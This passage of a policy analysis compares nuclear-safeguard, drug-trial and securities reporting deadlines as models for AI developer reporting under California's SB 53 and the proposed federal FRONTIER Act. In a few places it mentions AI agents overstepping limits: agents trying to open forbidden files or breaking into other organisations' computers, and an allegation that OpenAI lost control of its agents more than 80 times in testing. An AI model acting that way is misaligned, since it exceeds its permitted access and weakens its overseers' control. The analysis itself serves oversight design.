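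As of December 2026, the SEC's plan for half-yearly reporting is still only a proposal, but other regulators are preparing for it. On November 3, the board that oversees US auditors proposed a change that could make it easier for companies on a half-yearly schedule to raise capital (Corso, *PCAOB Floats Change That Could Aid Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). A&O Shearman expects final rules on several of the SEC's significant proposals in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

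There is a reasonable case for letting companies choose how often to report. In the study by Butler and colleagues, companies that chose to report more often benefited more clearly than those forced to, which suggests that companies have some idea of when extra reports are useful. A company that chose half-yearly reports against its investors' wishes might also see its share price fall. There are about 4,700 exchange-listed companies, so the SEC could compare those that switched to half-yearly reports with those that didn't.

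None of this helps an AI regulator much. California's SB 53 already lets a developer specify its own schedule for internal-use summaries, but no investor reads them and no share price falls if they come less often. The developers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to choose the longest interval. A comparison like the one Kraft and colleagues made would probably be impossible with 15 or fewer companies, all changing in other ways at the same time.

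### Nuclear safeguards: moving the deadline forward

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments that accept its full safeguards regularly report their stocks of material to it, and report any change in those stocks within 30 days after the end of the month in which it happened. They also send design information on each new nuclear facility, so that inspectors can plan how to monitor it.

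Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed technical terms that the agency agrees with each government, sets the deadline for design information. The 1976 version normally required it no later than 180 days before the facility first received nuclear material. Building a plant can take years. If a government decided on one in January 2000 and first delivered material in January 2005, it could wait until July 2004 to tell the agency, when the plant would be almost finished.

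In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. The IAEA's board responded in 1992 by making the deadline earlier. Under the modified Code 3.1, a government must provide preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises construction, whichever comes first. In the example, the agency would learn of the plant four and a half years earlier.

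Iran accepted the modified version in February 2003. In March 2007, it told the agency that it was suspending the change and returning to the 1976 version. On September 21, 2009, it told the agency that it was building a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that their intelligence services already knew about the site.

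Iran and the IAEA disagreed about whether Iran's notice was late. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, after returning to the old version, and that the plant would start operating in 2011. If the first material had arrived on January 1, 2011, the old deadline would have been July 5, 2010, so the notice was more than nine months early. The IAEA replied that Iran's safeguards agreement doesn't allow either side to change or suspend the Subsidiary Arrangements alone. On that view, the modified version had applied throughout, and the notice was about two years late. In a report that November, the agency also described satellite images of construction at the site in 2006 and allegations by other governments that design work had begun that year. If the allegations were right, Iran had started while it still accepted the modified version.

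Iran agreed to apply the modified version again under the 2015 nuclear deal, but stopped in February 2021. The IAEA maintained that the obligation had never lapsed.

Fordow shows why regular accounts can't replace early notice. The plant contained no nuclear material in 2009, so Iran's monthly and yearly accounts could have been accurate without mentioning it. Similarly, a quarterly report on an AI developer's existing models would leave out a training run that hasn't started, unless the report also covered plans.

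The Iranian case also shows that it matters a great deal who can change the deadline. Iran could at least argue that it had gone back to an easier rule. AI developers can get an easier rule much more simply, because SB 53 lets them rewrite their own definition of a "substantial" modification. A legislator could avoid such disputes by applying a new definition only to models on which work begins after the regulator has received it.

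The earlier trigger is harder to verify, however, because inspectors can see uranium arrive but can't see a government decide to build. In the nuclear case, the IAEA had satellite images, and foreign intelligence services had their own sources. Satellite images of a large data centre won't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so notice of planned training runs needs support from chip or cloud records. Even when a government gives notice late, inspectors may have a year or more before a nuclear plant opens, while the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples could finish a frontier-scale run in a month.

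However, an AI regulator has more power over a developer than the IAEA had over Iran. A national government can inspect and fine a company, while the IAEA could only report Iran, a sovereign state, to its board and the UN Security Council.

### Drug trials: too many urgent reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the opposite problem to the one at Fordow. It quickly receives reports of possible harm in drug trials, but many of them aren't useful.

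FDA rules require the sponsor of a drug trial, usually the company developing the drug, to send an expedited report within 15 calendar days when a patient has a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused. The report goes to the FDA and to all the investigators, the doctors running trials of that drug. If the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must notify the FDA within 7 days. The sponsor must also file an annual report summarising the year's safety information and each study's progress. This report is due within 60 days of the anniversary of the date the trials were allowed to begin.

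The 7-day limit for expedited reports runs from when the sponsor first receives the information, while the 15-day limit runs from when it determines that the information qualifies for a report. A sponsor can therefore take some time to investigate a less urgent case before the limit starts to run, but not a death. American AI laws do less to prevent delay in urgent cases, because the 24-hour limits in California and New York start only when the developer discovers an imminent risk.

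An expedited report of a single case rarely shows what caused the problem. If one elderly cancer patient in a trial has a heart attack, the drug may have caused it, or the patient might have had one anyway. If 12 patients who took the drug have heart attacks and only 3 in an equally large comparison group do, the drug is a much more likely cause. Sponsors used to send investigators many individual cases as they came in, with too little context to act on.

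In 2010, the FDA narrowed the rule. Sponsors should now send an individual case only if evidence suggests that the drug caused the event, as with a type of liver injury that is rare except as a drug reaction. For events that are common among the patients being studied, sponsors should compare the trial groups and report if the event is more frequent among those taking the drug.

The change in wording wasn't enough. In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), Jarow and colleagues at the FDA examined a random sample of 160 expedited reports sent to the agency's cancer-drug office after the new rule took effect. They judged only 22, or 14%, to be informative. At that rate, reviewers and the investigators who receive the reports each read about seven to find an informative one.

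Incentives probably explain part of this. A sponsor that leaves out an important reaction may face penalties and lawsuits, while an unnecessary report mostly burdens its readers. The audit covered one office and relied on reviewers' judgement of what was informative, so the proportion may differ for other kinds of drug.

American AI law currently errs in the other direction. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that California officials said the definition didn't cover the breach of Hugging Face. Legislators who widen it could easily end up with the FDA's problem, because AI agents take enormous numbers of actions and many look suspicious in isolation. For example, an agent that tries to open a file it has no permission to read may be misbehaving, or may just have the wrong file name.

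The drug rules suggest a way to divide these cases. A developer would report at once any event that is alarming by itself, such as an agent breaking into another organisation's computers. It would count ambiguous events and report the totals every quarter, together with the number of tasks its agents performed. A rise from 50 to 100 attempts to open forbidden files from one quarter to the next, for example, is less worrying if the agents performed twice as many tasks. If the rate rose sharply, the developer would send an earlier notice.

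Such counts would be less reliable than a drug trial's. A trial randomly assigns patients to the drug or a comparison group, and the drug stays the same. A developer might change its model, its monitoring and its agents' tasks in the same quarter, so a higher count could mean that the model had become more dangerous or that the monitoring had improved. Doctors and patients also see reactions for themselves, whereas an AI incident during internal use may be visible only to the developer.

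The FDA can order a sponsor to suspend a trial in response to a worrying report, so a 7-day deadline is useful even when the sponsor would prefer to continue. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53 to stop a training run or internal use, so a faster report mainly gives its officials more time to ask questions and warn others.

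## How could one rule combine milestone and periodic reports?

The simplest combined rule comes from a plan for a hypothetical AI project run by the US government. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the project's technical teams report to its leaders on three occasions:

- at a regular interval, such as every quarter
- each time effective compute rises by a set multiple
- whenever a model shows a capability on a list fixed in advance

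Each trigger covers a weakness in the others. If a model gained a dangerous ability with little extra compute, the capability trigger would require a report, provided somebody had tested for that ability. If nobody had, the quarterly report would at least describe the model within three months.

Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes the reports by urgency. Those due at a set interval or compute level can resemble the scorecards AI companies already produce. News of an unexpected capability may have to reach the leaders much faster, so she suggests adapting CRITIC, a system US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. CRITIC messages automatically take precedence over other traffic. In its first year, the system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a declassified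 CIA report she cites.

### From a government project to a private company

Her triggers don't include the start of a training run, the start of internal use or a release. This omission matters little in a government project, because she also wants a board with binding authority to approve new training runs and wider permissions for models, and the leaders don't need notice of their own decisions. A regulator doesn't take part in a private company's decisions, so a rule for companies should include those three events as triggers.

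A company also has more reason than the government project to read the triggers narrowly. In the government project, an internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team would receive the same reports as the leaders. At a company, the staff who estimate effective compute, or decide that a test result doesn't match the list, may be the only people who see the evidence. A legislator could require an outside auditor to check those estimates and decisions.

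Leaders who receive a bad report can pause their own project, but a regulator who receives one can stop a company only if the law allows it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal channel inside the project for employees who disagree with their managers, with a representative to keep them anonymous. An employee who takes a concern to a regulator is in a weaker position and may need legal protection from dismissal.

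### The FRONTIER Act's reporting duties

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would combine milestone-triggered, periodic and incident reports in one federal law. It would sort developers into three tiers using the compute, revenue and spending tests described earlier. Each tier would have to file its own reports and those required of the tiers below it. Most reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Very large developers would also have to hire a verifier, a private organisation licensed by the Under Secretary to assess whether a developer is controlling catastrophic risk adequately. The table is based on the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the bill as introduced.

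| Tier | Report | When it is due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Transparency report | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| All frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred | Under Secretary |
| All frontier developers | Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | Law enforcement |
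| Large | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | At least every 3 months, or on a schedule the Under Secretary agrees to | Under Secretary |
| Large | Reasons for a material change to the safety framework | 30 days after the change | The public |
| Large | Independent audit of compliance with the framework | Yearly; published within 30 days of receipt | The public, Under Secretary, attorneys general |
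| Large | Registration | Renewed yearly, or sooner if the details change or a model changes owner | Under Secretary |
| Very large | Verifier's assessment | At least every 6 months | Under Secretary and developer |
| Very large | Developer's response to the assessment | 30 days after receiving it | Under Secretary |
| Very large | Verifier's supplemental report | 7 days after the verifier determines that an earlier finding no longer holds | Under Secretary and developer |
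| Very large | Developer's response to the supplemental report | 21 days after receiving it | Under Secretary |
| Very large | Verifier's warning of an imminent catastrophic risk | 72 hours after the verifier's determination | Secretary of Commerce |

Several of these duties are stricter than their Californian equivalents. A developer would need the Under Secretary's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule, whereas under SB 53 it can choose any reasonable schedule itself. The Under Secretary would have to review every report. The definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, even if nobody is hurt.

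The Under Secretary would also set the criteria for a "substantial modification", which SB 53 leaves largely to developers. But the bill defines the term as a significant change in how a model is *deployed*, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, so a developer could argue that several weeks of further training, with no new feature, doesn't qualify.

The bill's largest omission is that it would not require anyone to tell the government when a training run is planned, has started or has passed 10^26 FLOP. Registration would give the Under Secretary the names, owners and contacts of large developers, but not a list of their models. Yet the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, first with a provisional order of up to 45 days and then with renewable orders of up to 90 days. The Secretary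 could therefore halt a training run that its developer had not been required to report. A verifier with continuous access might notice the run, but only the largest companies would have such a verifier.

### State laws, supporters and critics

Under the bill as introduced, states could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. States could still apply general laws, so California's claims against OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition would probably survive.

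The clause could create a gap in reporting. It has no delayed start date, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the channels for incident reports and quarterly summaries. If state laws stopped applying on enactment, developers might have nowhere to send some reports for six months. A transition clause could keep the state duties in force until the federal channels opened.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill after seven weeks of revising an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte argues that it focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models while giving companies clear rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports. In a statement archived by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called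 the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" but wanted further changes. The advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the bill, according to another release in the archive.

Critics have mostly objected to the bill's effect on state laws and its lack of protection for whistleblowers. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* makes both objections. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that the bill lets any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident confidentially, but omits the employment protections in the earlier draft. This omission weakens the whole reporting system, because an employee may be the only person who can tell the government that a milestone report is missing.

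In November, Trahan responded to the objection about state laws with a revised summary. It would make the clause a "federal floor", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That would please many critics, but it would give up much of the single national standard that the tech industry wants.

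The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, and its record listed no further action in early September (U.S. House of Representatives). The bill isn't law as of December 2026, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it after the current Congress ends on January 3. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but they will still need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. For that reason, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain.

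Other federal proposals contain fewer reporting duties or are less developed. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It exempts incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework in October that isn't yet a bill. It includes continuous testing, independent audits before release and reports of serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

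### One hypothetical year

To see what each kind of deadline contributes, suppose a developer decides on February 1, 2027 to train a model. Training begins March 1 on the 100,000-chip cluster from earlier examples and passes 10^26 FLOP on March 30. Staff start using the model on May 15, and the developer releases it on July 1.

Under the quarterly rule, the developer reports all of each quarter's events 15 days after the quarter ends, but doesn't have to report its plans. Under the milestone rule, it sends a notice within two weeks of each event. The table shows when the regulator first learns of each event from a report, and the lag in days, if the developer uses all the time allowed.

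| Event | Quarterly reports | Two-week notices | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to train, February 1 | April 15 (73) | February 15 (14) | February 15 (14) |
| Training begins, March 1 | April 15 (45) | March 15 (14) | March 15 (14) |
| Compute passes 10^26 FLOP, March 30 | April 15 (16) | April 13 (14) | April 13 (14) |
| Internal use begins, May 15 | July 15 (61) | May 29 (14) | May 29 (14) |
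| Release, July 1 | October 15 (106) | July 15 (14) | July 15 (14) |
| **Average lag** | **60 days** | **14 days** | **14 days** |
| **Reports covering the year** | **4** | **5** | **9** |

The regulator would hear about a public release on the day it happened, so the 106 days matter little in practice. The delay in reporting internal use is more serious, because the quarterly report that covers it arrives two weeks after the model's public release.

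If the developer obeys the milestone rule and also files quarterly reports, the regulator gets four more reports a year but doesn't learn of any event sooner. The quarterly reports become useful when the developer fails to report a milestone, or when something important happens that isn't on the list of milestones.

For example, suppose the developer wrongly decides that the first three events don't require notices. With milestone notices alone, the regulator first hears of the model on May 29, 117 days after the decision to train it. If quarterly reports are also required, it hears on April 15, 44 days sooner and a month before internal use begins. Or suppose the developer reports the training run but calls the internal use a trial, then cancels the release. With milestone notices alone, the regulator might never learn that staff were using the model. But the developer would have to list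 every model in internal use in its July 15 quarterly report, and leaving this one out would be a false statement.

In the same year, the EU's two-week notice would be due by February 15 if the developer knew on February 1 that the model would pass the EU's lower threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, the developer would have to publish a transparency report by July 1 and cover the internal use in its next quarterly summary, but would not have to report the first three events.

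Requiring plans in the quarterly reports would remove only some of the delay. The developer decided on the training run after the January report and started it before the April one, so the regulator would still have learned of it late. But if the April 15 report had to include planned internal use and releases, the regulator could learn of the internal use 30 days in advance and the release 77 days in advance.

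### Short notices with fuller reports later

The two-week deadline in the example is a compromise between speed and detail. A legislator can avoid the compromise by setting separate deadlines for a notice and a full report.

For internal use, the developer could send a one-page notice on May 15 with the model's name, its compute, who has access and any test results so far. A full report two weeks later would still reach the regulator 33 days before the release. For a planned training run, the notice could be due two weeks after the decision or on the day before training begins, whichever is earlier. Otherwise, a developer that decided on February 20 could wait until March 6, five days after training began.

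The FRONTIER Act bill similarly separates the stages. The verifier sends a supplemental report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the government doesn't have to wait for the developer's answer. The developer then has 7 days to tell the verifier what it will do, and the verifier has another 7 days to give its opinion.

### A longest gap between reports

A combined rule also needs a maximum time between reports, and the legislator has to decide which reports restart that time limit. If every milestone notice restarted a three-month limit, the developer in the example wouldn't have a periodic report due until October 15 and would file seven reports instead of nine.

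The developer would avoid the April and July reports, which fall in the busiest part of the year and are the ones that would reveal a missed milestone. A developer could even postpone its quarterly report indefinitely by sending a short notice about something minor every few weeks. Only a full report on all the company's models should therefore restart the time limit. Fixed calendar dates avoid this problem and let the regulator compare companies over the same period.

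### Updates limited to changes

After the first full report, a developer could report only what has changed. In the example, the October and January reports might be nil reports, since the developer has already notified the regulator of the release. The April and July reports could refer to the earlier notices instead of repeating them, leaving room for figures that milestone notices don't cover, such as the share of computing power used for automated research.

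A developer may disagree with the regulator about what counts as a change. A useful test is the one for the verifier's supplemental report in the FRONTIER Act bill, which is due when a finding in an earlier report no longer holds, whatever the reason. Nobody has to predict the relevant events, but the earlier report must contain specific claims. For example, it is possible to identify the day when "Two people review every change the model makes to the training code" stops being true, but "The company oversees its models appropriately" is too vague for that.

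Under the bill, an outside verifier makes this judgement, which reduces the developer's influence over the deadline. But the seven days start with the verifier's determination, so a slow investigation would still delay the report.

### One filing for several regulators

If the developer in the example owed the same nine reports to the federal government, California and New York, it would make 27 filings. A common form would reduce this to nine, each due by the strictest deadline. States that wanted more information could ask for it in an annex.

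The FRONTIER Act bill would create part of such a system by letting state attorneys general choose to receive the incident reports and quarterly summaries that developers send to the Under Secretary. But in California and New York, other offices now receive these reports, and the bill doesn't mention those offices. Sharing also increases the risk of leaks. If all 50 attorneys general opted in, a confidential account of a company's unreleased models would be stored on 50 more networks. To limit that risk, states might receive a summary first and the full report only on request.

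A federal floor would make a common form harder to achieve, because states could keep adding duties. The floor would still save work if each state accepted the federal filing for the part of its law that matched the federal requirements.

### Penalties for lateness

Under the FRONTIER Act bill, each day of a violation counts separately, with a maximum penalty of $1 million a day, so a report two weeks late could cost a developer $14 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. A daily penalty gives a developer that has missed a deadline more reason to still file the report.

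A daily penalty can also discourage a company from admitting a mistake. Suppose the developer realises on July 15 that it never sent the notice of training due on March 15. The notice is 122 days late and the developer could face a penalty of $122 million, so its lawyers might advise it to say nothing. A much lower maximum penalty for companies that report their own omissions would reduce this problem.

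The penalty should depend on the report as well. A late notice of internal use can deprive the regulator of its only chance to ask questions before release, while a late nil report mostly causes uncertainty. The bill already has a smaller penalty, $10,000 a day, for failing to register, and a legislator could apply it to late nil reports.

The rule needs a penalty for misleading reports separate from the one for late reports, since a company under pressure to file on time might file something misleading. The bill expressly forbids knowingly inaccurate statements in transparency reports, false information in registrations, and material misrepresentations in verifiers' reports and in developers' responses to verifiers' assessments. None of these clauses mentions the quarterly summaries, though the general federal law against lying to the government would probably cover them.

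### Would the important report get lost?

The main objection to combining the rules is that duties accumulate until nobody reads the reports properly. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, a very large developer would generate at least 12 routine documents a year for the Under Secretary: four quarterly summaries, two assessments by the verifier, two responses, public versions of the two assessments, an audit report and a registration. With five such companies, the Under Secretary would receive more than one document a week even if nothing went wrong.

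Incidents could add many more reports. The bill doesn't define "loss of control". California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and if each case had qualified, OpenAI alone might have owed more than 80 urgent reports. The FDA's experience with drug trials suggests that many such reports could be of little use, since reviewers found only 14% of a sample of urgent reports informative.

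The usual reply is that a regulator can handle reports differently depending on their urgency. It can give urgent notices their own channel and a duty officer, as CRITIC does, and process routine reports as part of its normal weekly work. It can also group similar minor incidents into one quarterly count.

The reading may be manageable too. Suppose a notice or nil report takes an hour to read and a full report takes 30. In the example year, the regulator would spend 127 hours reading five notices, two nil reports and four full reports (two quarterly, one on the internal use and one on the release). For 15 developers, that would be about 1,900 hours, or roughly one person's working year. That is only slightly more than the 1,800 hours it would take to read four full quarterly reports from each.

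This reply assumes that each developer trains one large model a year. If each trained three on the same pattern, and every quarterly report needed a full review, the total would rise to about 4,700 hours, more than two people could handle. Full reports would take most of that time, and notices only 225 hours. A regulator short of staff could therefore shorten the quarterly reports or review some of them less closely, while keeping every notice.
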